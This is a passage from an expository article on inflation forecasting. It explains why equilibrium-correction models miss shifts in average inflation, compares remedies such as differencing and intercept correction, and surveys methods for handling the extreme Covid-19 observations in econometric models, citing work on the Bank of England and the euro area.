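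Other changes in the dynamics produce errors that average zero over many years, but not necessarily over a short episode. Suppose that r rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the average stays at 2%. A year-ahead forecast made when inflation is 6% will then be about one point too low, and one made when inflation is 1% will be about a quarter of a point too high. In a surge, inflation stays well above its average, so every error is positive, and a forecaster could easily mistake this for a shift in the average.

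### Hedgehog charts

Because y_T cancels out, the expected error is the same at every later forecast origin. The table continues the example, assuming no further disturbances, and also shows the errors of a random walk.

| Quarters since the shift | Inflation (%) | Model's forecast for a year later | Outturn a year later | Model's error | Random walk's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.36 | +2.36 | +2.36 |
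| 4 | 4.36 | 2.97 | 5.33 | +2.36 | +0.97 |
| 8 | 5.33 | 3.36 | 5.73 | +2.36 | +0.40 |
| 20 | 5.95 | 3.62 | 5.98 | +2.36 | +0.03 |

The model's forecasts rise with inflation only because they start from a higher value. Five years after the shift, the model still predicts a fall towards 2%. Clements and Hendry call such models equilibrium-correction models because their forecasts always move back towards a built-in average, even after the economy's actual average has changed. Most of the models that central banks use are of this type, including VARs and DSGE models.

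In a chart of successive forecasts against actual inflation, each forecast leaves the inflation curve and bends back towards the old average, so the lines look like a hedgehog's spines. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024), a post on the Bank's staff blog, includes such a chart of the Bank's inflation forecasts since 2011. From late 2021 inflation repeatedly exceeded the forecasts, while the fall that began in late 2022 was closer to what the Bank had predicted.

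They also found that the median error was close to zero at every horizon, and concluded that there was no evidence of systematic bias over the longer sample. That is fair for 2011–24 as a whole, but the median is a poor test for a shift because it hardly changes if forecasts are unbiased for ten years and then too low for 18 months.

Hedgehog charts can also mislead in the other direction, because successive forecasts overlap. The error in a year-ahead forecast includes every disturbance of the next four quarters, so a single large shock causes errors of the same sign in the four forecasts made before it. Four spines that fall short may therefore reflect one shock. Errors in one-quarter-ahead forecasts don't overlap, so they are better evidence of a shift.

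Forecasters had good reason to keep the old average. *A Randomized Missing Data Approach to Robust Filtering and Forecasting* (April 2021) reports that fixing an autoregression's mean at the 2% target made its inflation forecasts much better, and takes this as a sign that inflation targeting had worked. The finding was reasonable for the data it came from, but anyone who applied it in the following months would have assumed a 2% average just before that assumption failed.

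Re-estimating the model helps only slowly. After 100 quarters with inflation around 2% and eight around 6%, the sample average is still only 2.3%. But Castle and colleagues point out that an unmodelled shift also pushes the estimate of r towards 1, because a lasting gap from the old average looks like a very persistent disturbance. An autoregression with r equal to 1 and no constant is a random walk, so a model re-estimated after a shift can adapt to it without modelling it. This may partly explain why Frydman and Tabor's estimate of persistence in US inflation rose slightly above 1 from 2021.

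### Forecasts that adapt

Econometricians have several ways to make a forecast recover after a shift, and all of them remove or replace the old average. The simplest is the random walk, whose error in the table shrinks from 2.4 points to almost nothing. Another is differencing, in which the forecaster models changes in inflation instead of its level. Subtracting the equation for last quarter from the equation for this quarter gives

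yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = r(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

and m has disappeared. The forecast for next quarter is the latest value plus r times the latest change. If inflation has just risen from 4% to 5%, this forecast is 5.8%, while the original model predicts a fall to 4.4%.

Intercept correction keeps the original model but adds a constant, usually the latest error or an average of recent ones. Suppose inflation has settled at 6% but the model's average is still 2%, so it predicted 5.2% for the latest quarter. Adding the 0.8-point error at every step keeps the forecast at 6%. Clements and Hendry show that correcting by the latest error turns the model into its differenced form, so intercept correction and differencing protect a forecast in a similar way.

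Clements and Hendry's main example is M1, a narrow measure of British money. In 1984 banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and people held more money in them. A model estimated on data up to mid-1985, which had been stable for almost a decade, predicted falls in real M1 during its fastest rise on record, and almost all the actual values lay outside the model's 95% intervals. Differencing the same estimated equation removed the bias, while an intercept correction based on the last two errors removed only part of it.

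This protection makes forecasts noisier, because the latest figure contains random disturbances as well as useful information. In the example, the error of a differenced forecast for next quarter is eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, which contains two disturbances instead of one, so the typical error is about 41% larger than that of the correct model. Intercept corrections amplify the noise over longer horizons. A chance disturbance of half a point in the latest quarter moves the corrected year-ahead forecast by about 1.7 points.

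For the random walk the trade-off is easy to calculate. Let V be the variance of inflation around its average. If nothing has shifted, the mean squared errors at horizon h are

- model: V(1 − r²ʰ)
- random walk: 2V(1 − rʰ)

When average inflation is stable, the random walk's mean squared error exceeds the model's by V(1 − rʰ)², where V is the variance of inflation around its average, r is the persistence of inflation from one period to the next, and h is the forecast horizon. With r = 0.8 and h = 4, the random walk's typical error is 19% larger than the model's. After a shift of size d has worked through, the model's bias adds d²(1 − rʰ)² to its mean squared error, and the random walk's is unchanged. The random walk is therefore more accurate, at any horizon, when d is larger than the standard deviation of inflation around its average. It isn't worth protecting against small shifts, but it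 is worth protecting against a four-point shift in a country where inflation normally stays within a point of its target.

The evidence from real forecasts is mixed, as this calculation would suggest. Clements and Hendry cite a study in which the Norwegian central bank's model did best and a twice-differenced forecast did worst over a single period of 12 quarters. When the researchers split that period into three and restarted the forecasts each time, the twice-differenced forecast did best, because more of the forecasts began after a shift. In US data, *Predicting Inflation* (2010) compares the median of a survey of professional forecasters with forecasts that assume no change. The survey was more accurate for the current quarter, but probabilistic no-change forecasts were as good or better two to five quarters ahead. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that several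 adjustments that protect an econometric model reduce it to a naive forecast of this kind, which helps to explain why naive forecasts are hard to beat.

More elaborate adjustments can make forecasts worse. Castle and colleagues fitted a wage equation to British data for 1862–2009 and forecast wage growth for 2010–18. Without allowing for past shifts, the typical error was 1.9 points. Adding the shifts found by their search algorithm made the equation fit the past much better but raised the typical error to 3.4 points. Also allowing for changes in the dynamics reduced it to 2.6, still worse than a plain autoregression at 1.7. In their simulations, a correct model was often no longer the most accurate after it was made robust. *postshock* (2026), which presents software for forecasting after shocks, cites research by Chevillon showing that the success of intercept corrections depends on the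 horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift.

In the Bank of England's comparison for 2015–25, the random walk's typical error a year ahead was 1.4 times the Bank's. A random walk forecasts no change, which protects against a single lasting shift but does badly when inflation rises steeply and then falls, as it did in Britain. Inflation was 4.9% at the end of 2021 and 10.8% a year later, so a forecast of no change would have been almost six points too low. A forecast of 10.8% made at the end of 2022 would have been about four points too high by the third quarter of 2023.

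In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), Castle, Doornik and Hendry designed their trend-updating method, mentioned in the first section, for this case. When one-step-ahead forecast errors are large, growing and of the same sign, inflation is moving along a new trend, and a constant correction will always be too small. They attribute the Bank's errors to slow reactions as well as unpredictable shocks. The gains they report may partly reflect hindsight, since they developed the method in response to the episode on which they tested it. An estimated trend also fails when inflation changes direction.

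### One reading of 6%

All these devices rely on recent data, and the most recent data are the hardest to interpret. Suppose inflation has been 2% and the latest reading is 6%. The model predicts 3.64% a year later and the random walk predicts 6%. A shift in the average to 6% would by itself raise inflation to only 2.8% in its first quarter, so a jump straight to 6% also needs an extra disturbance, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The table gives the expected errors of both forecasts under three explanations of the reading.

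| Explanation | Expected inflation a year later (%) | Model's error | Random walk's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average has moved to 6% | 6.00 | +2.36 | 0 |
| A passing spike that fades at the usual rate | 3.64 | 0 | −2.36 |
| An outlier that vanishes next quarter | 2.00 | −1.64 | −4.00 |

The random walk's forecast of 6% is right if the average has moved, and the model's forecast of 3.64% is right if the rise is a passing spike. The wrong forecast will miss by 2.4 points. The forecaster can't tell which case applies from the 6% reading, because it is the same in both. A forecaster who rules out a one-quarter outlier and puts the probability of a shift at p would minimise the expected squared error by forecasting 3.64 + 2.36p. Even odds give 4.8%, which will be 1.2 points wrong either way. The forecaster has to estimate p from something other than the inflation figure.

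The next inflation reading does little to distinguish a shift in the average from a temporary spike. The expected reading is 6% after a shift and 5.2% after a spike, a difference of 0.8 points. If ordinary quarterly disturbances also have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a central bank would need about four quarters of forecast errors averaging 0.8 points to reject the old average at the usual 5% level.

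### The dispute over "transitory" inflation

For much of 2021, Federal Reserve officials described the rise in US inflation as "transitory", while the economist Larry Summers warned that it could last. A Cato Institute commentary blamed groupthink for the Bank of England's mistakes and suggested that one independent thinker like Summers on its Monetary Policy Committee could have changed its decisions. It noted that Megan Greene, whom the chancellor chose for the committee in 2023, was still calling inflation transitory in early 2022.

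People who called inflation transitory thought that m was still 2% and that e had been large. Their opponents thought that m had risen, or would rise if the central bank did nothing. The first few readings fitted both views, so both sides had to rely on other evidence, such as the causes of the price rises, the strength of demand, and what workers and firms expected. Stevanović, for example, corrected US forecasts with errors from the late 1970s, in effect assuming that the rise would persist as it did then.

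The outcome didn't clearly prove either side right. British inflation kept rising for more than a year, which doesn't fit a passing spike well, but new shocks to energy and food prices caused much of the later rise. It then fell quickly, though not as far as the Bank predicted. After 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low. Bank staff think second-round effects from wages explain some of this, but in January 2026 they still couldn't rule out a lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and pay. A forecaster in the autumn of 2021 therefore had little chance of telling from the inflation data whether the rise in inflation would last. Coroneo makes the related point that forecasts can be rational when made but look inefficient after a structural change.

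### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, an American economist, gave a different explanation of why models break down. In 1976 he wrote that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". He reasoned that households and firms base their decisions partly on what they expect the government and central bank to do. A model's coefficients summarise those decisions under the old policy, so when the policy changes, behaviour and the coefficients change too. The standard example is the Phillips curve. Earlier data seemed to show that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but once people expected the higher inflation they built it into wages, and the trade-off disappeared. In the equation above, a central bank that stopped resisting inflation would change r and m, because people would no longer expect a return to 2%.

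Hendry accepts that models break down but denies that Lucas explained why. He argues that people in an economy with unexpected shifts can't know its true structure, so sensible people would use simple rules, such as expecting the latest rate of change to continue. These rules stay the same when policy changes, although the forecasts they produce don't. He also thinks Lucas confused a change in policymakers' rule with a change in a policy instrument's setting under the same rule, which a good model can handle. Even if policy did alter the dynamics, his simulations suggest the change would often go undetected and would not disrupt forecasts, so it can't be the usual cause of dramatic forecast failures.

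Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, conclude that a model can forecast badly because of a shift unrelated to policy and still give the right answer about the effect of a policy. They call this "almost the opposite" of Lucas's conclusion. Their example is a model of taxes and benefits that accurately predicts how a change in tax rates affects revenue, but forecasts total revenue badly because consumer spending has shifted. A random walk might forecast better, but it would be useless to a finance minister because it contains no tax rate.

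Hendry's reply is persuasive about sudden, large failures, but it doesn't remove Lucas's concern. His claim about expectations describes what sensible people would do, which isn't evidence that they do it. Policymakers should also fear the undetected changes, as he admits, because a model estimated across them can give the wrong sign for the effect of a policy. His later work with Castle and Doornik shows that changed dynamics can move the average, so the two explanations overlap. If people lost faith in the 2% target, inflation would become more persistent and its average would probably rise, and Lucas and Hendry could both cite this as support.

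The British evidence since 2020 fits Hendry's account better, although it is far from decisive. The Bank's target stayed at 2%, so there was no announced change of policy rule to alter behaviour. Kanngiesser and Willems did find faults in the relations behind the Bank's forecasts. When the Bank predicted strong wage growth, inflation two and three years later tended to be higher than it had forecast, which suggests that it underestimated the pass-through from wages to prices. But they estimated this over the whole period since 2011, with a method that gives less weight to unusual observations, so it is better evidence of a coefficient that was wrong all along than of one that changed with policy.

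### Shifts after the forecast

No device protects a forecast against a shift that comes after it. In the first row of the hedgehog table, the random walk's error is 2.36 points, the same as the model's, because the latest value is still 2% and does not yet reflect the shift. A differenced forecast or an intercept correction would fail in the same way, since the latest change and the latest error are both zero. Hendry and Mizon state this as a general result, and Clements and Hendry say that avoiding large errors in such cases "would take a magician". They claim only to prevent the run of poor forecasts that follows the shift.

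Judgements of the Bank should therefore depend on when it made each forecast. In *Fixing forecasting at the Bank of England*, Stephen Millard notes that in August 2021 the Bank predicted inflation of 2.5% for the end of 2022, when the actual figure was 10.7%. He accepts that nobody that August could have foreseen the invasion of Ukraine, but suggests that the Bank's continued underestimates in 2022 are open to criticism. Castle makes the same exception for her own method in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, describing its forecasts as very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift".

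That exception covers more forecasts than it may seem to. With a horizon of a year, a shift causes errors in the four quarterly forecasts made before it. In the example, these errors are 2.4, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8 points, starting with the most recent forecast. Even a forecaster who recognised every shift immediately would make them. In Britain, gas prices surged in late 2021 and the invasion followed in February 2022, so for much of that period a one-year forecast had another large shock still ahead of it.

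## Extreme temporary observations: what Covid-19 did to estimated models

Extreme observations can spoil a model's forecasts even if the economy soon returns to normal, because forecasters re-estimate their models as new data arrive and the extreme months change the coefficients. In April 2020 the US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points to 14.7%, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, warned that the pandemic months would distort estimates from every later sample that includes them. Econometricians soon proposed several remedies, most of which reduce the influence of those months on the coefficients in similar ways but lead to very different estimates of how uncertain the future is.

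### How one observation changes a slope

Least squares, the standard way to estimate an equation, chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. For a line through the origin, y = bx + e, the estimate is

b = Σxy / Σx²

Suppose that in past data Σx² is 100 and Σxy is 50, so b is 0.5. If x is typically about 1, this represents around a hundred observations. Now add one more pair, x = 10 and y = −8. It contributes 100 to Σx², as much as all the earlier data together, and −80 to Σxy:

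b = (50 − 80) / (100 + 100) = −0.15

A single observation has reversed the sign of the relation. The old slope predicted y = 5 for this pair, so its error was −13 and its squared error 169. Moving the slope to −0.15 reduces that squared error to about 42 and adds about 42 to the squared errors of the older pairs combined. Least squares gives the new slope because the total is lower.

If the new pair gets one hundredth of the weight of the others, the slope is (50 − 0.8)/(100 + 1), or 0.49, almost the same as before. If an observation's disturbance has a standard deviation s times the normal one, its weight should be 1/s². A weight of one hundredth therefore suits a month in which disturbances were ten times their usual size. Dividing an observation's x and y by its s before running the regression has the same effect.

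The slope can change a great deal even if y is not unusual. With x = 10 and y = 0, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Something similar happened to inflation equations in 2020, when output collapsed and inflation barely moved. For the euro area, Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, found that three quarterly observations cut the estimated effect of economic slack on inflation by 40 to 50%.

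Down-weighting is right only if the extreme month provides little information about normal times. Davis and Ng (2022), in *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shocks*, take the opposite view that extreme values are highly informative. They cite an old result that when disturbances follow the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no average, the best linear unbiased estimate uses only the observation with the largest x. In the example, the slope would be −8/10, or −0.8. The same data therefore support any slope from 0.5 to −0.8, depending on what the forecaster assumes about the disturbances.

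The damage can be worse in a vector autoregression, because each forecast feeds into the next. Lenza and Primiceri estimated a monthly US model of unemployment, employment, consumption and prices with 13 lags, using data from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated March to May 2020 as ordinary months, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment exploded over time instead of fading. They also estimated the strength of the prior, which normally keeps the coefficients close to simple values. Fitting the three extreme months required large changes in the coefficients, so the estimated prior became looser for the whole sample.

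### Dropping the months or giving each one a dummy

The simplest remedy is to leave the worst months out of the estimation. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested this in real time by publishing a forecast at the end of every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Their model, built years earlier, combines eight monthly and three quarterly US series, including consumer prices. They estimated its coefficients on data up to January 2020 and made no judgemental adjustments. The forecasts still started from the latest figures, including those for months left out of the estimation.

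In the second quarter of 2020, the model did badly compared with the median of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. In April its data didn't yet show how severe the downturn was. By June they did, but its forecasts were too pessimistic because shocks fade slowly in the model. From July onwards its forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's. Governments lifted restrictions only gradually, and the recovery was slow, as it had been after earlier recessions, although many commentators had expected a quick rebound. Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out March to June 2020 and using all later data.

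A dummy variable, which equals 1 in one month and 0 in all others, gives almost the same coefficients. In the example, a dummy for the extreme pair would have a coefficient of −13, the pair's error would be zero, and the slope would return to 0.5. But a model with lags also uses the extreme value to predict later months. With 13 lags, the April 2020 figures help to predict every month up to May 2021, so a dummy for April alone does not fully remove their influence.

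Both methods leave the model with almost no record of the pandemic's volatility. A month with its own dummy has no error, so it adds nothing to the estimated variance that forecasters use to calculate their intervals. According to Bobeica and Hartwig, Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens tried a dummy for every month since March 2020 and obtained implausibly narrow forecast intervals.

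In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia adds intercept shifts for the pandemic months, with a prior on their size. With a loose prior, the shifts absorb everything unusual about those months, as ordinary dummies do, while a prior that holds the shifts close to zero makes the model treat the months as normal data. In his application, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the signal from the pandemic.

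### A larger variance that decays

Lenza and Primiceri keep the pandemic months but change the assumed size of their disturbances. Their model is

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

where y is the list of variables, C the constants, the B's the coefficients on past values, ε the disturbances and s a scale factor that is 1 before March 2020. It takes a separate value in each of March, April and May, and then decays:

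s = 1 + (s_May − 1)ρʲ

where j is the number of months since May 2020 and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed. Dividing all the data for a month by s turns this back into an ordinary vector autoregression. The factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April had about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month. The coefficients were therefore very close to those from dropping the three months.

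When Lenza and Primiceri forecast employment, consumption and prices, dropping the pandemic months gave intervals that they considered far too narrow. Their data ended in May 2020, so the sample could not show how quickly volatility would fall, and they assumed that ρ, which governs the speed of that fall, was probably around 0.8. If typical disturbances started at 20 times their normal size, they would then still be five times normal in December 2020 and 2.3 times normal in May 2021.

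Schorfheide and Song tried the same method in their own model and reached the opposite judgement. Its point forecasts were similar, but its intervals were unreasonably wide because the scale factor decayed too slowly. Lenza and Primiceri originally wrote that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it may do so. A sensible forecaster in the summer of 2020 would have wanted wider intervals than before the pandemic, but would mostly have had to guess how much wider.

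The single scale factor is also a strong simplification. It multiplies the disturbances of every variable by the same amount, although unemployment was far more volatile than prices in spring 2020. Lenza and Primiceri defend it as an approximation for a period when all variables had record movements.

### Volatility with an outlier term

Many forecasting models already let the size of disturbances change over time, which economists call stochastic volatility. Large changes tend to follow large changes, so these models assume that volatility is persistent. That suits a recession better than a single freak month. Carriero and his colleagues therefore add a separate term for outliers. Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, sets out the model, which looks like this if one leaves aside the links between variables:

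disturbance = o · e^(h/2) · z

hₜ = μ + φ(hₜ₋₁ − μ) + uₜ

Here z is a standard normal draw and h is the persistent part of volatility, which returns to its average μ at a speed set by φ. The outlier term o equals 1 in regular months, but occasionally takes a value drawn uniformly between 2 and 20 for one month.

Suppose a disturbance is ten times its usual size and φ is 0.98 a month. If the model attributes all of it to h, it will forecast disturbances about six times their usual size a year later. If the model attributes it to o, it will forecast disturbances of the usual size the following month. A second and third large disturbance make a lasting rise in h more plausible. Schorfheide and Song describe this approach as a substantial improvement on the forecasts of ordinary stochastic-volatility models, and as an automatic method that could adapt to future outliers with other causes. The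 method is not fully automatic, however. An earlier version of the outlier term, for inflation alone, had a maximum of 10, and Carriero and his colleagues raised it to 20 after seeing the pandemic data.

### Fat-tailed errors

Bobeica and Hartwig replace the normal distribution of the disturbances with Student's t, which has fatter tails. The lower its degrees of freedom, ν, the more common extreme draws are. With a ν of 4, a disturbance ten standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 7,000 draws.

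This changes the weights automatically. In an equation for one variable, an observation whose error is k times the usual scale gets a weight of

(ν + 1) / (ν + k²)

An error of the usual size gets a weight of 1. In the example, if errors are usually about 1, the extreme pair has an error of −13 and gets a weight of 5/(4 + 169), or about 0.03. The slope settles at about 0.46. The forecaster doesn't have to identify the unusual months in advance.

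The method treats extreme disturbances as independent, so one extreme month doesn't make another more likely. In the euro-area model, adding the 2020 data reduced the central estimate of ν from 4.3 to 3.3, which made the forecast intervals only slightly wider. The pre-pandemic data were already strong evidence for fat tails, which supports the method as a general description of economic data and not just a way to handle 2020.

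### Health data as an explanation

Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, argues that Covid wasn't an unusually large economic shock but a new, non-economic one that persisted. She measures it with monthly US hospitalisations, positive tests and deaths, and regresses each economic series X on the growth of one of these indicators, v:

Xₜ = d + γDₜ + β₀vₜ + β₁vₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ

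Some versions include the dummy D for March 2020. The remainder x is the series with the estimated effect of Covid removed, and Ng uses it in place of the published figures. Without any adjustment, her summary measure of US economic activity would have been 19 standard deviations from its average in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 financial crisis.

After removing the Covid effects in this way, she found that responses to ordinary economic shocks were similar to those estimated before 2020. Responses to the Covid shock were much larger but didn't last as long. Her four ways of treating March and April 2020 gave quite different responses.

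The choice of health measure matters too. Positive tests rose from about 876,000 in April 2020 to 6.3 million in December, when economic activity had largely recovered, so the number of cases would be a poor guide to output. The growth of cases fits better, but most of its variation comes from the first jump, from 16 recorded cases in February to nearly 197,000 in March. Ng had to assume one hospital admission in February because the recorded number was zero, which would have made the growth rate impossible to calculate.

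Ng's method can account for the effects of a second wave, which a dummy for spring 2020 can't. But a forecaster who uses it also needs to forecast the epidemic, and an accurate forecast interval would have to include the uncertainty about the epidemic.

| Treatment | Assumption about persistence | Point forecasts | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The pandemic months are ordinary data | Distorted, sometimes explosive | Unreliable |
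| Dropping the months | Effects fade as usual, volatility returns to normal at once | Close to those of the pre-pandemic model | Narrow |
| Dummies | Each month's disturbance is a one-off | Close to dropping, apart from the effect of lags | Narrow |
| Larger variance for spring 2020 | Volatility stays high and decays at one rate | Close to dropping | Wide, then gradually narrower |
| Volatility with an outlier term | Some jumps vanish after a month, others last | Much less sensitive to extreme months | Narrower after a spike than with ordinary stochastic volatility |
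| Fat-tailed errors | Extreme disturbances are independent | Close to those of the pre-pandemic model | Slightly wider at all times |
| Health indicators | The shock lasts as long as the epidemic data imply | Depend on a forecast of the epidemic | Should include uncertainty about the epidemic |

### The euro-area test

Most of this work concerns US output and employment. Bobeica and Hartwig instead tested how the pandemic affected models of euro-area inflation. They began with Phillips curves for core inflation, in this form:

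πₜ = α + ρπₜ₋₁ + βyₜ₋₁ + γexpₜ + μimpₜ₋₂ + εₜ

Here π is inflation, y is a measure of economic slack, exp is expected inflation from a survey and imp is import prices. They combined four measures of slack with ten treatments of expectations to get 40 versions, and estimated each one on data up to the end of 2019 and again with the first three quarters of 2020 added. The added data weakened the estimated effect of slack, β, and strengthened the effects of past inflation and expectations. None of these changes was statistically significant, but forecasts from some measures of slack fell and those from others rose. The average over all 40 hardly changed.

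Allowing for fat-tailed errors did not fix these equations. To find out why, Bobeica and Hartwig estimated a simpler Phillips curve in several ways, with the output gap as the only measure of slack.

| Estimation method | Slope, data to end of 2019 | Slope, data to 2020 Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, inflation equation alone | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Fat-tailed errors, inflation equation alone | 0.089 | 0.059 |
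| Fat-tailed errors, inflation and output gap together | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| Inflation equation alone, using volatility estimated from both | 0.086 | 0.084 |

In an equation for inflation alone, a quarter can be identified as unusual only from its inflation error, and inflation was not unusual in 2020. The quarter when output collapsed therefore kept its full weight and flattened the slope, as the pair x = 10 and y = 0 did in the example. When the model estimates inflation and output together, the huge output error identifies the quarter as unusual for both, and the slope stays the same.

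They then used a vector autoregression with seven variables, including GDP, consumer prices and the price of oil, on data starting in 1980. With normal errors, adding the 2020 data made output respond more persistently to its own shocks and weakened the response of inflation. With fat-tailed errors, both responses barely changed. A larger model with 23 variables gave explosive results under normal errors until they strengthened the prior. The explosive version scored better than the stable one on the usual statistical measure of fit, so a forecaster who relied on fit alone would have chosen the wrong model.

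To see how much the coefficients mattered for forecasts, Bobeica and Hartwig started every forecast from the same data in late 2020 and changed only the estimation sample. Adding the pandemic quarters visibly moved the small model's forecasts, but not those of the fat-tailed model or the large model with a strong prior, which both predicted that inflation would return to just below 2%. In 2021 there were too few outturns to measure accuracy, so the first version of the study judged forecasts by their stability.

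The published version, *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling* (Bobeica and Hartwig, 2023), also compares forecast accuracy. The model with fat-tailed errors forecast better than the one with normal errors when neither used information from outside the model. The sizeable gains during the pandemic, however, came from adding meaningful information of this kind.

The 2021 version shows how they added such information. One method uses official projections for the other variables as conditioning assumptions. It worked if they imposed enough paths, but fixing only the oil price or the interest rate left some forecasts explosive. The other method uses the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, without treating its figures as certain. The model simulates many possible paths of inflation, π₁ to π_N, and the forecaster gives them new weights w that solve

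minimise Σwᵢ ln(Nwᵢ) subject to Σwᵢπᵢ = survey forecast

This technique, called entropic tilting, changes the model's forecast distribution as little as possible while making its average match the survey. If the distribution is normal, this shifts it without changing its width. Bobeica and Hartwig found that matching the survey's five-year inflation forecast was enough to stabilise the model's forecasts, and that matching its shorter forecasts gave the path a more plausible shape. They cite other euro-area work in which matching the survey's spread as well as its average made forecasts worse.

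Survey forecasts had also helped before the pandemic. Ganics and Odendahl (2023) found that a euro-area model was consistently too optimistic about growth after the 2008 financial crisis, and that adding survey forecasts reduced the damage from structural breaks. Forecasters' judgement does not help when they make the same mistake as the model, as many did about inflation in 2021. If they expect inflation to return quickly to 2%, tilting the model towards their survey will pull its forecast towards 2%.

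### Do the 2020 observations still need special treatment?

Waiting for more data won't solve the problem. In the least-squares example, the extreme pair has as much weight as a hundred ordinary pairs. Even if every later observation fitted the old slope of 0.5, it would take another 2,400 of them, or 200 years of monthly data, to bring the estimate back to 0.45.

Researchers still routinely treat the Covid period separately, though this doesn't show that every model needs it. Schorfheide and Song's *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2024) excludes the crisis months from estimation. Barigozzi, Lissona and Tonni's *Large datasets for the euro area and its member countries* (2024) presents 1,136 economic series, which they update every month. The June 2026 version of the paper still describes code for handling outliers and the Covid period as part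 of the package.

Some methods reduce the influence of extreme observations by looking further ahead. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2022, revised August 2026), Hamilton, Ma and Xi extract common business-cycle movements from many series, using the errors of simple two-year-ahead forecasts instead of monthly changes. If a series follows a random walk, a two-year error is the sum of 24 monthly disturbances, so one extreme month has less influence. Its excess kurtosis, the amount above a normal distribution's, falls in inverse proportion to the horizon. In one of their examples, the chance of an error more than four standard deviations from zero falls from 1.4% at one month to 0.005% at two years. They expect one-month-ahead errors to need a further correction for outliers, so the result is little help in forecasting next month's prices.

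Another possibility is to use a flexible model that doesn't treat 2020 specially. *Inflation forecasting in turbulent times* (Ertl, Fortin, Hlouskova and colleagues, 2024) compares Bayesian vector autoregressions that have fat-tailed errors or changing volatility with a range of other models, forecasting inflation in euro-area countries that depended heavily on Russian energy. These autoregressions did best in every country on a score that rewards giving high probability to what happens. This is good evidence that such models describe uncertainty better, but weaker evidence that their central forecasts were right.

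Special treatment of the pandemic observations would be a mistake if the pandemic permanently changed how the economy works. Hartwig argues in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19* that the forecaster should then keep the recent data and discount the older data. In 2020 and 2021, he and most others thought it was too early to tell whether it had.

### An outlier in output, but not clearly in prices

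An outlier is an extreme observation after which the variable returns to its old behaviour. Output in 2020 fits this definition reasonably well. It fell far more than it normally does, and much of the activity came back once governments eased the restrictions. Ng found that Covid shocks had short-lived effects, and Davis and Ng found the same for disasters in general. Although the disturbances of the spring were outliers, the level of output didn't recover immediately. Schorfheide and Song's model forecast well after June 2020 because it assumed that the remaining effects would last.

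Euro area prices were not outliers in 2020, as core inflation moved little. But O'Brien, Dumoncel and Gonçalves (2021), in *The role of demand and supply factors in HICP inflation*, were already warning that established relations between inflation and its causes might not hold for shocks as large as Covid-19, or might not scale up with them.

In early 2021 the rise in prices still looked like one-off events. An ECB blog post that April pointed to low oil prices a year earlier, which pushed up the annual rate, and to a new German carbon charge on fuels. It also described a shift in spending from travel and hospitality towards groceries and home equipment. The first two effects would last only a year, so treating them as temporary was reasonable. But the pandemic kept producing new disturbances. VoxEU's *The euro area Phillips curve*, a column based on Bobeica and Hartwig's work, noted that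 the mix of shocks was changing as the recovery progressed.

Outlier models fit the later data badly because they assume that extreme months are isolated, while US inflation exceeded private forecasts in almost every month of 2021. A fat-tailed model would treat each high reading in such a run as a separate outlier and give it little weight. This protects its estimates from months like April 2020 but also makes them slower to reflect a change in average inflation. After 100 quarters of 2% inflation and eight of 6%, an ordinary average reaches only 2.3%. If a typical disturbance is half a percentage point, a fat-tailed model with a ν of 4 gives each of the eight new readings a weight of about 0.07, and its estimated average reaches only 2.02%.

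For inflation, this favours treatments that apply only to particular months. Dropping March to June 2020 leaves the data for 2021 at full weight, so they can still change the model. Lenza and Primiceri's method is an intermediate case, because its common scale factor discounts prices along with the other variables. If volatility had decayed as they first assumed, price data for May 2021 would have had about a fifth of their normal weight, even though the reason for discounting them was a collapse in employment a year earlier.

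Their June 2020 forecast shows the limits of repairing a model this way. It used the private forecasters' path for unemployment, which fell to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% by the end of 2021. Given that path, the model predicted that prices would dip, rebound and return to their historical trend. The method had kept three chaotic months from distorting relations estimated on data since 1988, but those relations did not describe an economy reopening after a shutdown.

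## Samples with no comparable episode: the miss of 2021

Even a model whose estimates the pandemic data had not distorted could forecast badly in 2021, because the decades before 2020 contained so little high inflation. Inflation in rich countries was low and stable from the mid-1980s, a period economists call the Great Moderation and many extend to 2020. An equation estimated mostly on those years has coefficients that suit calm conditions, even if its form is right. Stevanović calls this a problem of sample composition and blames it for most of the failure to forecast US inflation in 2021.

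### What a calm sample leaves out

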